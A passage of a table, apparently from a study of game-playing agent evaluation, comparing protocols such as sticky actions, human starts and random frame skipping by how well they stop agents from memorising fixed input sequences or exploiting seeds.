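|---|---|---|---|---|
| Idle steps | Agent needs one sequence per start | No effect | Up to 30 times as many cases to check | No effect |
| Human starts | Agent needs one sequence per start | No effect | Little effect | Little effect |
| Random replacement | Breaks long sequences | Fails about as often as the game replaces an input | Little effect | Little effect unless one wrong move is fatal |
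| Random frame skipping | Breaks sequences that need exact timing | Agent waits for a suitable decision | Little effect | No effect |
| Sticky actions | Breaks sequences with many changes of input | 77% instead of 6% in the example | Little effect if delays are visible | Little effect |
| Unpredictable new state before each draw | Breaks sequences that depend on a draw | Stops them | Makes the seed useless | No effect |
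| Modified game | Breaks sequences that the change affects | No effect | No effect | Exposes shortcuts that the change removes |
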